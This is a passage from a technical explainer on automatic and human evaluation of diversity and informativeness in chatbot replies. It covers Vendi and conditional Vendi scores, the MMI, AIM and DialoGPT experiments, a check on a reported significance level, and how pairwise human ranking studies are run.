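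The score still depends on who or what judges the similarities. If one embedding model gives two replies a similarity of 0.5, their Vendi score is 1.75, but if another gives them 0.8, it is 1.38. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore uses the same embedding model for all the systems it compares, and computes the score separately for each prompt before combining the results. The score also depends on the formula. With the similarity of 0.9 assumed earlier for chatbot B's evasions, the Vendi score is 1.42, whereas Reeve and colleagues' measure gave 1.08.

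Stasaski and Hearst instead measured diversity with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another (the second must be true if the first is), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They had a trained model compare every pair of replies in both directions, and added 1 for each contradiction, 0 for each neutral result and −1 for each entailment. Suppose somebody asks about a film, and the replies are "I loved it", "I liked it" and "I hated it". Loving it entails liking it (−1), but liking it doesn't entail loving it (0). "I hated it" contradicts both other replies in both directions (+4), so the total is 3.

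Counting contradictions handles opposite opinions well, but many varied replies don't contradict one another. After "What did you do at the weekend?", accounts of a hike, a wedding and a broken bike are all neutral to each other, so the set scores 0. Stasaski and Hearst also tried counting neutral pairs as 1 and, in another version, weighting each contradiction or entailment by the model's confidence in it. The totals grow with the number of replies, so all three versions can only compare sets of equal size.

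### Testing metrics on form and content

Researchers can check a quality metric against human ratings, but Tevet and Berant doubted whether people could rate diversity reliably. They therefore had models or people write sets of texts at controlled levels of diversity, and measured how well each metric's scores tracked those levels. The tasks were ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a line of film dialogue from its first three words.

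The decoding test varied temperature, τ, which controls how predictable a language model's word choices are. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and these probabilities are raised to the power 1/τ and rescaled to add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Tevet and Berant had language models write sets of ten texts at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. For a story about a fire next door, a temperature of 0.25 repeatedly produced "It was a fire". At 1.1, one of the endings was "It turned out to be a mechanic".

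For the content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure. They then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the content but changing the form. This gave 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low content diversity for each task, all meant to vary in wording. One prompt asked what somebody had missed in the first 20 minutes. The high-diversity set included "You won't believe what happened!" and "Why do you even care?", while the low-diversity set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Distinct-1 is 0.88 for the high-diversity set and 0.80 for the low-diversity set, whose five replies all mean "not much".

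Ten other crowdworkers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score and the control. Here distinct-n is averaged over n from 1 to 5. BERT-STS is a model trained on human ratings of how similar two sentences are in meaning, and Sentence-BERT represents each sentence as a single vector.

| Score | Temperature: stories | Temperature: replies | Temperature: film lines | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: film lines |
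|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Shared n-grams (cosine) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n correlated with temperature more closely than human ratings did, but it was a poor measure of content diversity. The correlations understate this contrast because the content test has only two levels of diversity. Even a score that separated them perfectly would have a ρ of only about 0.87, so the human raters' 0.85 for stories is nearly the maximum. For replies, the best possible cut-off on distinct-n classified 67% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, 79% for Sentence-BERT and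 81% for people.

Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, because the metrics that count words correlated best with temperature. This is plausible and fits many of the sample texts, but the endings written at high temperatures were often nonsense, and raters may have given them low scores for that reason. The result also depended on which parameter the researchers varied. When they limited the model's choice to the k most probable words and varied k instead of temperature, the correlation between distinct-n and k on stories was only 0.20.

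The content test didn't fully separate form from content either. Tevet and Berant found it almost impossible to vary content without varying the wording, and distinct-n's 0.57 on stories shows that the wording did differ between the two groups. When they asked raters specifically about the form of the Reddit replies, the ratings still had a correlation of 0.56 with the content instruction. The correlation rose only to 0.63 when they asked about diversity in general, and to 0.67 when they asked about content.

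They therefore collected 6,000 sets and selected 3,000 in which distinct-n could not distinguish high-content sets from low-content ones. To do this, they sorted the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40 with similar scores, and took equal numbers of high-content and low-content sets from each group. On a sample of the selected sets, Sentence-BERT, the best automatic metric, had correlations of 0.68, 0.60 and 0.75 on the three tasks, while people had 0.78, 0.70 and 0.84. People's advantage over the metric was therefore not due only to differences in wording.

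Stasaski and Hearst ran their metric on Tevet and Berant's Reddit replies. The version that uses the model's confidence had a correlation of 0.62 with the content instruction, close to the human raters' 0.63. Sentence-BERT's 0.59 was not significantly different. The confidence version's correlation with temperature was only 0.44. The version that counts neutral pairs as diverse correlated more strongly with temperature (0.72) than with content (0.24).

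However, the metric seems to work mostly by detecting replies that mean the same thing, rather than by detecting contradictions. In the content test, the number of entailments in a set had a correlation of −0.65 with human ratings of diversity, while the number of contradictions had a correlation of 0.46. Counting entailments alone therefore tracked the ratings as well as the best version of the full metric, which reached 0.64.

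### When the replies are poor

In pilot studies by Tevet and Berant, graduate students in language processing gave low diversity ratings to sets of replies that were varied but badly written. For the main study, the researchers had crowdworkers rate the quality of one reply first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. They also had each worker write a reply before rating, to ensure the worker had read the prompt. They kept the sets small because the students had found it difficult to judge more than ten replies at once. The paper gives no figures for the effect of poor quality, so it is hard to tell how large it was or how much these steps reduced it.

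Whether this is a bias depends on what the researcher wants to know. A set of random words is varied in a sense, but nobody would want a chatbot to produce it. Automatic metrics usually have the opposite fault and give such a set a high score.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala extended this kind of test to commonsense generation, in which a model must write sensible sentences that contain given words. Three language models wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others in the set. They also made low-quality sets by asking for nonsense, shuffling the nouns, or shuffling all the words.

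They used GPT-4o instead of crowdworkers to judge diversity. When asked which of two sets was more diverse, GPT-4o picked the second one shown 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They therefore had it score each set from 1 to 5, repeated this five times, and compared the averages. On 70 pairs of sets, five people trained in linguistic annotation agreed with GPT-4o's preference 80.6% of the time on average. The people agreed only moderately with one another (Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for several raters, was 0.45), so GPT-4o could hardly have agreed with all of them much more often.

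The table shows how often five of the twelve metrics agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the sentences, and the two sets in each pair were either both high quality or both low quality.

| Metric | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (3-grams) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Entropy of bigrams | 59.2% | 65.9% |
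| Average distance between embeddings | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score with embeddings | 80.2% | 81.1% |

On good sentences, self-BLEU agreed with the judge about as often as the average distance between embeddings did. On bad ones it agreed much less often than chance, because sentences in random word order share almost no three-word sequences and so score as extremely diverse. A Vendi score based on n-grams instead of embeddings failed in the same way, agreeing with the judge 28.8% of the time, so the problem is comparing words rather than the formula that combines the comparisons.

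The low-quality results need some caution, because the 70 pairs that people checked were all of high quality. Nobody tested whether GPT-4o's scores for nonsense agreed with human scores, and GPT-4o had been told not to count nonsense as diversity. The advantage of embeddings varied with the task. When the task was to explain why a statement makes no sense, self-BLEU agreed with the judge 77.3% of the time and the Vendi score 77.4%.

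Diversity scores based on embeddings don't measure quality either. The average Vendi score was 2.67 for ordinary sets of sentences and 2.72 for the same sentences with their words in random order. A researcher who ranked systems by this score alone could rank one that wrote gibberish as high as one that wrote coherent text, so they would need a separate measure of quality.

### Separating the model's variety from the prompts'

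The Vendi score of pooled replies is ambiguous in the same way as pooled entropy. In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026) split this score into two factors, using only one reply per prompt.

Their method needs a table of similarities between the prompts, K_S, as well as the table for the replies, K_T. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a third, K_S∘K_T, in which two exchanges count as similar only if both their prompts and their replies are similar. Let H(K) be the entropy of a table's eigenvalues after dividing the table by the number of exchanges, in natural logarithms. Then

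Conditional-Vendi(T|S) = exp(H(K_S∘K_T) − H(K_S))

Information-Vendi(S;T) = exp(H(K_S) + H(K_T) − H(K_S∘K_T))

Vendi(T) = Conditional-Vendi(T|S) × Information-Vendi(S;T)

Conditional-Vendi measures the diversity due to the model, and Information-Vendi measures the diversity that depends on the prompts. They correspond to H(T|S) and I(S;T) in the earlier identity H(T) = H(T|S) + I(S;T), expressed as effective numbers.

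Suppose a chatbot receives four prompts, two about what to cook and two about which film to watch. For simplicity, two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they are on the same topic and 0 if not, and two replies have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if not.

| Replies to the four prompts | Vendi | Conditional-Vendi | Information-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, soup, *Alien*, *Alien* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
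| "No idea", "Hard to say", "No idea", "Hard to say" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Soup, curry, *Alien*, *Heat* | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The two factors distinguish the useful but repetitive chatbot from the evasive one, which the plain Vendi score can't do. But this works only because some of the prompts count as similar. If all four counted as unrelated, Conditional-Vendi would be 1 for all three chatbots, and the random evasions would appear to depend on the prompts. A setting called the bandwidth determines how alike two prompts must be to count as similar. Jalali and colleagues chose the smallest bandwidth that kept the score stable when they repeated the calculation. This makes the result reproducible but doesn't ensure that prompts with the same meaning count as the same.

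In one test of Conditional-Vendi, an image generator drew up to ten kinds of animal. When the prompts specified only "an animal", both the Vendi score and Conditional-Vendi rose with the number of kinds. When the prompts specified the kind of animal, the Vendi score still rose, but Conditional-Vendi rose only slightly, as it should if the variety comes from the prompts.

The method needs a lot of data. In a test on image-caption pairs, the full score still hadn't converged at 25,000 pairs. An approximation that keeps only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues and spreads the remainder equally among them converged before 15,000.

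In the main language-model experiment, Llama 2 wrote 20,000 short stories at each of four temperatures. The stories covered ten genres, with twenty subjects and themes in each. The second row of the table uses a related entropy that depends on the squares of the eigenvalues, which is faster to compute and needs fewer samples.

| Score | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
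| Conditional-Vendi | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Conditional-RKE | 41.5 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 48.5 |

Both scores rise steadily, as they should if they measure the variety that the model itself adds. But Conditional-Vendi rises only about 9% over the whole range, and Tevet and Berant's decoding test suggests that temperature mainly changes wording. The experiment had no human ratings of the stories and no sets with controlled content, so a higher score could mean more kinds of story or the same kinds in different words.

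## Two dialogue experiments that confused and then separated the two qualities

Two experiments on bland replies, both by researchers at Microsoft, show what can happen when a diversity score is used to measure informativeness. In 2015, Li and colleagues changed how a chatbot chooses its replies and described the result as a gain in diversity. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues, including several members of the first team, wrote that this had conflated informativeness with diversity, and trained a chatbot with a separate objective for each. Both teams computed distinct-n and had crowdworkers compare the systems, so we can check where the scores agree with human judgement.

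### Choosing replies that depend on the prompt

Instead of the reply with the highest p(T|S), which was often a bland one, Li and colleagues looked for the reply with the highest value of

log [p(S,T) / (p(S) p(T))] = log p(T|S) − log p(T)

The average of this quantity is the mutual information. Its second term lowers the score of any reply that is common whatever the prompt. Li and colleagues gave that term a weight, λ, to control the size of the penalty:

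T̂ = arg max [log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)]

With λ = 0, this is the old rule.

Suppose that three people in a hundred answer "what is your name?" with "I don't know", and one answers "I'm Robert". In the film subtitles that Li and colleagues used, 0.45% of sentences contained the words "I don't know", so let 0.0045 be the value of p(T) for that reply. Let "I'm Robert" have a p(T) of 0.0001. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

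| Reply | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −5.1 | −1.2 | 2.7 |
| "I'm Robert" | −6.6 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

The name overtakes the bland reply once λ is above about 0.29.

A reply can also have a low p(T) because it is ungrammatical, and Li and colleagues found that their program tended to pick such replies. They therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence, because the bad grammar tended to appear towards the end. They called this version MMI-antiLM, where MMI stands for maximum mutual information and LM for language model.

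Their other version uses Bayes' theorem, by which

log p(T) = log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T)

Substituting this into the rule gives

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T) − λ log p(S)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it can't affect the choice. That leaves

T̂ = arg max [(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)]

The new quantity, p(S|T), measures how easily one could guess the prompt from the reply. Li and colleagues estimated it with a second network trained on the same exchanges with prompts and replies swapped. The program can't compute p(S|T) until it has a complete reply, so it first generates a long list of candidates in the ordinary way, then reorders them by a weighted sum of the two log-probabilities and the reply's length. This version is called MMI-bidi, short for "bidirectional".

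Reordering a list of candidate replies helps only if the list contains a good one. On film dialogue, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the plain network's replies. MMI-bidi, which reorders complete replies, raised distinct-2 on this data from 0.014 to 0.030, while MMI-antiLM, which applies its penalty during generation, raised it to 0.066. To get varied lists, Li and colleagues kept 200 partial replies at each step. Jiang and de Rijke objected that this was slow, that the method needed an extra model, and that it didn't learn its weights from the training data.

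### Why the method looked like a cure for lack of diversity

Neither formula compares one reply with another. Li and colleagues wrote that they wanted a single non-trivial reply, in contrast to earlier work on producing several different outputs. But they called the objective "diversity-promoting" in the title, and apart from BLEU their only automatic scores were distinct-1 and distinct-2.

The two aims are closely connected for this kind of program, which always chooses the top-scoring reply. It gives the same reply each time it receives the same prompt, so its diversity per prompt, H(T|S), is 0. Its diversity across prompts, H(T), therefore equals the mutual information between prompt and reply, and it was natural to measure the improvement with a diversity score.

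A program could also reach a high H(T) by answering every prompt with different nonsense. The second network gives some protection against this because it was trained on human exchanges, but distinct-2 gives none.

Li and colleagues tested their systems on Twitter conversations. The table below includes two older systems that treat a message as text to "translate" into a reply. The last column shows MMI-bidi's lead over each of the other systems in the human study.

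| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | MMI-bidi's lead with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| Plain network, one word at a time | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.08 |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 | – |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 | – |
| Translation-based | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 | 0.29 |
| Translation-based, reordered by a network | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 | 0.28 |

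For the human study, crowdworkers compared pairs of replies to 1,000 of the test prompts. Five of them judged which reply in each pair was better, with ties allowed. The lead is the average difference between the two systems' scores. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a lead of 0.29 means MMI-bidi's share of wins was 29 percentage points larger than its share of losses. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.035 either way, so all four leads are well above zero.

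Distinct-2 and human preference ranked the neural systems that people compared in the same order, but the translation-based system broke the pattern. It had a higher distinct-2 than MMI-bidi (0.351 against 0.270), yet lost to it by 0.29 in the human comparison, a much larger margin than the bland plain network's. Li and colleagues noted this contrast. Lack of training data doesn't explain the loss, since the translation-based systems learned from 50 million exchanges and the networks from 23 million.

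BLEU's ranking was closer to the human ranking here than distinct-2's was, although BLEU put the reordered translation system above the plain network, whereas people ranked those two the other way round. The conditions were unusually favourable to BLEU. Each prompt had several references, and the test conversations were chosen partly for being interesting, so dull replies tended to score badly. Li and colleagues had also tuned the weights in their formulas to maximise BLEU on similar data.

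The instructions to the judges matter more because they almost describe what the objective rewards. Li and colleagues told the judges to prefer the reply that was more specific to the message and what came before it, and to mark down generic ones. The study is therefore good evidence that the method makes replies more specific, but weaker evidence that people would like them better without such instructions. In a separate study, seven judges per reply rated overall quality without that instruction, and MMI-bidi averaged 3.84 out of 5. They rated no other system, so this score can't be compared with anything.

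The judges weren't asked about variety. They saw two replies to one prompt, so they couldn't have known whether a system had given the same reply to many other people.

Li and colleagues report in a footnote that they once tried to increase diversity directly. They added an existing method that favours candidates worded differently from the others. This varied the words but not the meanings (for example, "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue"), and the system performed no better.

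Despite that footnote, the group's later work explicitly used lexical diversity as a stand-in for informativeness. *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (2017), which shares several authors with both experiments, introduced it as a raw but automatic measure of "informativeness and diversity". The paper's own results show the weakness of this measure. One of its chatbots had a distinct-2 of 5.9% and the baseline had 14.4%, yet when crowdworkers compared the two for informativeness, the scores were 49.9% and 50.1%.

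### One objective for each quality

Zhang and colleagues called their first model AIM, for adversarial information maximization. They trained it to raise the sum of two quantities, one meant for diversity and one for informativeness:

L = L_GAN + λ L_MI

with λ set to 0.1. (GAN stands for generative adversarial network.)

The adversarial part uses a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the chatbot's replies from human ones. It turns the prompt, the human reply and the chatbot's reply into vectors s, t and t̃, and computes the gap

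cos(s, t) − cos(s, t̃)

Training adjusts the discriminator to widen the gap and the chatbot to narrow it. If the chatbot answers every prompt with "I don't know", the discriminator can learn to place that phrase far from most prompts, and the chatbot then has to write something else. In theory, training ends when the chatbot's replies have the same distribution as human replies, and therefore the same variety.

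The two qualities are less separate than their names suggest, because the gap depends on how well each reply matches its prompt. A chatbot can narrow the gap by giving more relevant replies as well as more varied ones.

The chatbot also adds a vector of random numbers to its representation of the prompt, so it can answer the same prompt in different ways. H(T|S) therefore no longer has to be 0, as it did for Li and colleagues' program, and the two qualities can be separated. But the published diversity scores pool replies to 2,000 different prompts, so they measure diversity across prompts and can't show whether the random vector increased diversity per prompt.

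For informativeness, Zhang and colleagues wanted to raise the mutual information between the prompt and the chatbot's reply. By definition,

I(S;T) = H(S) − H(S|T) = H(S) + E[log p(S|T)]

where E is the average over prompts and the chatbot's replies to them. The exact p(S|T) is out of reach, because computing it would mean working out how probable the reply is after every possible prompt. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the estimate of another network, q(S|T), that tries to reconstruct the prompt from the reply. On average, an estimated distribution can't give the true prompts a higher log-probability than the correct distribution does, so

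I(S;T) ≥ H(S) + E[log q(S|T)] ≥ E[log q(S|T)]

The last expression is L_MI. The second step holds because H(S) is never negative.

The earlier chatbot C gives a different fitting reply to each of four equally likely prompts, so its mutual information is 2 bits. If q assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right prompt each time, the tighter bound is 2 + log₂ 0.9, or about 1.85 bits. Chatbot A says "I don't know" to all four, so the best q assigns each prompt a probability of 1/4, and the bound is 2 + log₂ 0.25 = 0.

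Without H(S), the bound is useless as an estimate of mutual information, because the logarithm of a probability is never above 0 and mutual information is never below 0. It still works for training because the chatbot doesn't affect H(S), so raising the bound without H(S) raises the full bound by the same amount.

During training, the chatbot writes a reply and receives log q(S|T) as a reward. Replies with an above-average reward become more probable, and the rest become less probable. This is the main practical difference from the method of Li and colleagues, who trained their network in the usual way and used their formula only to choose among finished candidates. Zhang and colleagues also objected to the adjustable λ in the earlier formula because any value other than 1 departs from true mutual information.

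### Does the dual objective raise diversity?

The network q can become bland too, and guess the same common prompt whatever the reply is. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a second model, DAIM (the D is for "dual"), that treats the two directions alike. Starting from a human reply T, q writes a prompt S̃. A discriminator compares S̃ with the real prompt, and the chatbot receives a reward for giving the human reply a high probability after S̃. The added information term is

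E[log p(T|S̃)]

By the same reasoning as before, this is a lower bound on the mutual information between S̃ and T, which is

I(S̃;T) = H(T) − H(T|S̃)

Zhang and colleagues argue that this term should also make the chatbot more diverse. Both q and H(T|S̃) stay fixed while training adjusts the chatbot, so raising the mutual information would mean raising H(T), the entropy of the replies.

The argument fails because the replies in this term come from the dataset. H(T) is the entropy of what people wrote, so changing the chatbot can't alter it. If the dataset contains four equally common replies, H(T) is 2 bits, even if the chatbot says "I don't know" to everyone. With q fixed, both terms on the right are constant, so the mutual information is too. Training can only bring the bound closer to the mutual information, by making the chatbot better at predicting human replies from artificial prompts.

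The reasoning is sounder for the original AIM term, in which the chatbot writes T, so a rise in mutual information can raise H(T).

DAIM's replies were more varied than AIM's, with a distinct-2 of 0.220 against 0.205 on Reddit conversations and 0.137 against 0.092 on Twitter. Perhaps training to predict every human reply, including the rare ones, makes the chatbot less likely to rely on a few phrases. A better q may also give more accurate rewards in the other half of the training. Either effect would be indirect and doesn't follow from the equation.

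One of the paper's reviewers, whose comments NeurIPS (2018) published, wasn't sure the dual objective was necessary. The reviewer wondered what q could learn when a reply is much shorter than its prompt, and suggested a simpler estimate that divides the likelihood of the reply given its own prompt by the sum of its likelihoods given each prompt in the batch. A bland reply would get a low value because it is about as likely given the other prompts.

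### Metric scores against human rankings

Zhang and colleagues trained five systems on Reddit exchanges: AIM, DAIM, a plain network, a version with only the adversarial part (cGAN), and their own implementation of MMI-bidi. The last row of the table gives the scores of human replies.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Entropy of 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 0.040 | 0.153 | 6.81 |
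| MMI | 1.87 | 0.046 | 0.127 | 7.14 |
| cGAN | 1.83 | 0.052 | 0.199 | 7.86 |
| AIM | 2.04 | 0.050 | 0.205 | 8.01 |
| DAIM | 1.93 | 0.054 | 0.220 | 8.13 |
| People | – | 0.129 | 0.616 | 9.57 |

In the human study, seven crowdworkers saw each pair of replies to 600 prompts and ranked the two for informativeness and for relevance. The percentages below are the scores of the first system named, so 50% is a draw.

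| Comparison | Informativeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| MMI against plain network | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| cGAN against plain network | 51.3% | 50.8% |
| AIM against plain network | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| DAIM against plain network | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| cGAN against MMI | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| AIM against MMI | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| DAIM against MMI | 51.6% | 49.7% |
| People against DAIM | 61.5% | 60.0% |

DAIM's distinct-2 is 73% higher than MMI's, but human judges would prefer it for informativeness in only about 52 of 100 comparisons. The two systems are level on relevance. The cGAN system, which has only the part meant for diversity, has a distinct-2 57% higher than MMI's, but human judges rated it slightly worse than MMI on both informativeness and relevance.

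MMI has a lower distinct-2 than the plain network, yet human judges rated it slightly higher. This mismatch depends on the metric, since MMI scores higher on both distinct-1 and entropy. Longer replies could explain the lower distinct-2 and higher entropy, but they should also have lowered distinct-1. The mismatch also depends on the data, since on Twitter MMI had the higher distinct-2 both in Zhang and colleagues' experiment (0.105 against 0.084) and in Li and colleagues', where its score was more than twice the plain network's.

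The sample replies show how variety and informativeness can differ. To the question "Why would he throw a lighter at you?", the plain network answered "I don't know", and AIM answered "Though he didn't use a potato." AIM's reply will score higher on any diversity metric because "potato" is a rare word in a rare sentence, but the reply may not be more informative.

Zhang and colleagues say that automatic metrics can't easily measure informativeness, so they used human judges to assess informativeness and metrics to assess diversity. Their tables of automatic scores contain no estimate of mutual information, the quantity they trained the model to raise, and the judges did not rate diversity. The results therefore don't show whether the informativeness objective raised mutual information, or whether people would have noticed the extra variety.

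The systems without the information term provide the best evidence of what each part did. Adding the adversarial part to the plain network, which gives cGAN, raised distinct-2 from 0.153 to 0.199. Adding the information term as well, which gives AIM, raised it only to 0.205, but human judges favoured AIM over the plain network on informativeness by slightly more than they favoured cGAN, at 52.2% against 51.3%. This would be expected if the two parts had separate effects, but the difference in human judgements is less than one percentage point and may be sampling error.

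### How certain is 51.6%?

Six hundred prompts with seven judges each make 4,200 judgements. If every judge had to choose one of the two replies, and all the judgements were independent, the standard error of a percentage near 50% would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,200) ≈ 0.0077

or 0.77 percentage points. DAIM's 51.6% is 1.6 points above a draw, which is 2.07 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a result at least that far from 50% about one time in 26, so p is about 0.04. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.00001.

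Judges who read the same pair of replies tend to agree, so the true error is larger. If all seven always agreed, there would in effect be only 600 judgements, and p would be about 0.43. The table also had sixteen results, so even if all the systems were equally good, we would expect nearly one result to look significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Comparable studies by overlapping teams had much larger p-values. The gap is the difference between the two systems' scores, so 51.6% against 48.4% is 3.2 points. The 2019 row, from *DIALOGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), compares how human-like two sets of replies seemed.

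| Study | Gap | Judgements | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* | 4.2 points | 3,500 | 0.003 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | 3.2 points | 4,200 | below 0.00001 |
| Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019 | 3.3 points | 6,000 | 0.009 |

For p to be below 0.00001, the result has to be about 4.4 standard errors from a draw, so the standard error must have been at most 0.36 points, less than half of the simple figure. Ties could reduce the standard error, because a tie adds nothing to the spread of the scores if it gives each system half a point. But to explain this on their own, ties would have to make up about 78% of all judgements. In *Conversing by Reading* (2019), where four judges compared each pair on a five-point scale, between 16% and 28% of answers were neutral. In the DialoGPT study, between 4% and 10% were, although Zhang, Sun and colleagues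 suspect that the clear-cut examples used to train the judges pushed answers towards the extremes.

Graded answers could also help explain the reported p-value. The 2017 study let judges choose "clearly" or "maybe" for either reply, or "about the same", and converted the answers to scores between 0 and 1. Suppose the 2018 study did the same, and every judge chose a "maybe" worth 0.75 to one reply and 0.25 to the other. The standard error would halve, and p would fall to about 0.00003. Even in this extreme case, p would reach the reported value only if there were also some ties. In the 2017 study, where seven judges rated each of 500 pairs, the 95% intervals extended 1.3 to 1.7 points either way. Simple forced choices would have given 1.7, so the grading didn't reduce the error by much.

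The calculation may also contain a mistake. The two scores always add up to 100%, so the standard error of the gap between them is twice that of either score. Mistakenly dividing the 3.2-point gap by the standard error of a single score would give 4.1 standard errors, and a modest number of ties would account for the remaining discrepancy.

Other statements in the paper also imply an unusually small error. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that MMI was significantly better than the plain network, but the simple test gives a p of 0.19 for informativeness and 0.02 for relevance. The main paper gives neither the number of ties nor the name of the test. It refers to a supplement with charts of the judgements, where the spread of answers could be checked.

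Two of the results don't depend on the answer. DAIM's 53.2% against the plain network is 4.1 simple standard errors above an even split, and the human replies' 61.5% against DAIM is about 15 above. DAIM may be more informative than MMI, but this is unproven, and any advantage is small. One NeurIPS reviewer called the improvements minor and noted that choosing between AIM and DAIM involves trading off informativeness and diversity.

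### What became of the method

Both experiments used small networks trained from scratch on short exchanges from social media or films. Chatbots in 2026 are far larger and learn in other ways, so the experiments' percentages don't show how bland or varied their replies are. A lack of variety in those replies may also have other causes. However, the separation of informativeness from diversity doesn't depend on the network, and it reappeared in a bigger model the following year.

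In 2019, Zhang, Sun and colleagues released DialoGPT, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They returned to Li and colleagues' approach of choosing among finished replies. The program writes 16 replies to a prompt, choosing each word at random from the ten most probable. A second model then estimates the probability of the prompt given each reply, and the program outputs the reply for which this probability is highest. Another version uses beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial replies at each step.

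The table compares both with the plain model, which takes the most probable word each time. Three crowdworkers judged each pair of replies to 2,000 prompts. The last column leaves out neutral answers.

| Version | BLEU-4 | Distinct-2 | Judged more informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6% | 26.3% | – |
| Beam search | 7.9% | 48.7% | 40%, against 54% for plain |
| Chosen by p(S\|T) | 3.9% | 45.6% | 54%, against 41% for plain |

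Beam search and selection by p(S|T) raised distinct-2 by similar amounts but moved informativeness in opposite directions. BLEU was no better as a measure of informativeness, since the version that people found least informative scored highest. These margins are much wider than those of 2018, and each is based on 6,000 judgements, so sampling error is not a serious worry.

People even found the replies chosen by p(S|T) more informative than the real replies from Reddit, by 50% to 46%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues attributed this to the real replies, many of which were erratic or relied on internet jokes the judges didn't know. One judge complained that a popular meme didn't sound human. Whether a system beats human replies therefore depends a good deal on which human replies it is compared with.

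Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried to train DialoGPT on the p(S|T) reward, as in the 2018 experiment. The reward rose steadily, but the model soon learned to repeat the prompt. They call this a locally optimal solution and suspect that the newer type of network reaches it more easily because it is more powerful. But repeating the prompt gives the highest possible mutual information, so by that measure the solution is globally optimal. Choosing among 16 ordinary replies avoids the problem because a copy of the prompt is seldom one of them.

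## How human ranking studies are run and what their questions measure

In a pairwise ranking study, judges see two replies to the same prompt and say which is better on a stated quality. Most of the human judgements of MMI, AIM and DialoGPT came from such studies. The results depend on details that the final percentages don't show, such as how judges could record a tie and exactly what the researchers asked them.

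### From prompts to judgements

Researchers first choose a sample of prompts. For DialoGPT, Zhang, Sun and colleagues took 2,000 at random from a test set of 6,000 Reddit conversations. For *DialogBERT*, Gu, Yoo and Ha (2020) took 200 from DailyDialog, because everyday small talk is easier for crowdworkers to judge. The system that ranks best on small talk may not rank best on technical questions.

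Next, researchers decide which systems to pair. k systems form k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, so three systems form 3 pairs and 28 form 378. If three judges compared each of the 378 pairs on 2,000 prompts, the study would need almost 2.3 million judgements. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore compared the plain DialoGPT with five alternatives and ran only one other comparison.

The version of a rival system that researchers use also matters. Gu and colleagues report that judges found DialogBERT more informative than DialoGPT in 40% of comparisons and less informative in 12%. But the DialoGPT they tested had 12.7 million parameters, while the main released model has 345 million.

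The judges shouldn't know which system wrote which reply, and the order of the two replies should be random. If the order is fixed, a habit of choosing one side will look like a preference for a system. GPT-4o had such a habit when it judged diversity. Random order spreads the effect evenly over both systems, although it doesn't remove the habit.

Several judges usually compare each pair of replies. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of choosing the reply that most people would prefer, the majority of three judges will choose it 78% of the time, and the majority of seven 87%. For comparing whole systems, however, money is better spent on new prompts than on extra judges, because judges of the same pair tend to agree and each extra judgement of it adds less information than a judgement of a new pair.

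Researchers still need at least two judges on some pairs to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa compares pₒ, the share of cases in which two judges agree, with pₑ, the share in which they would agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

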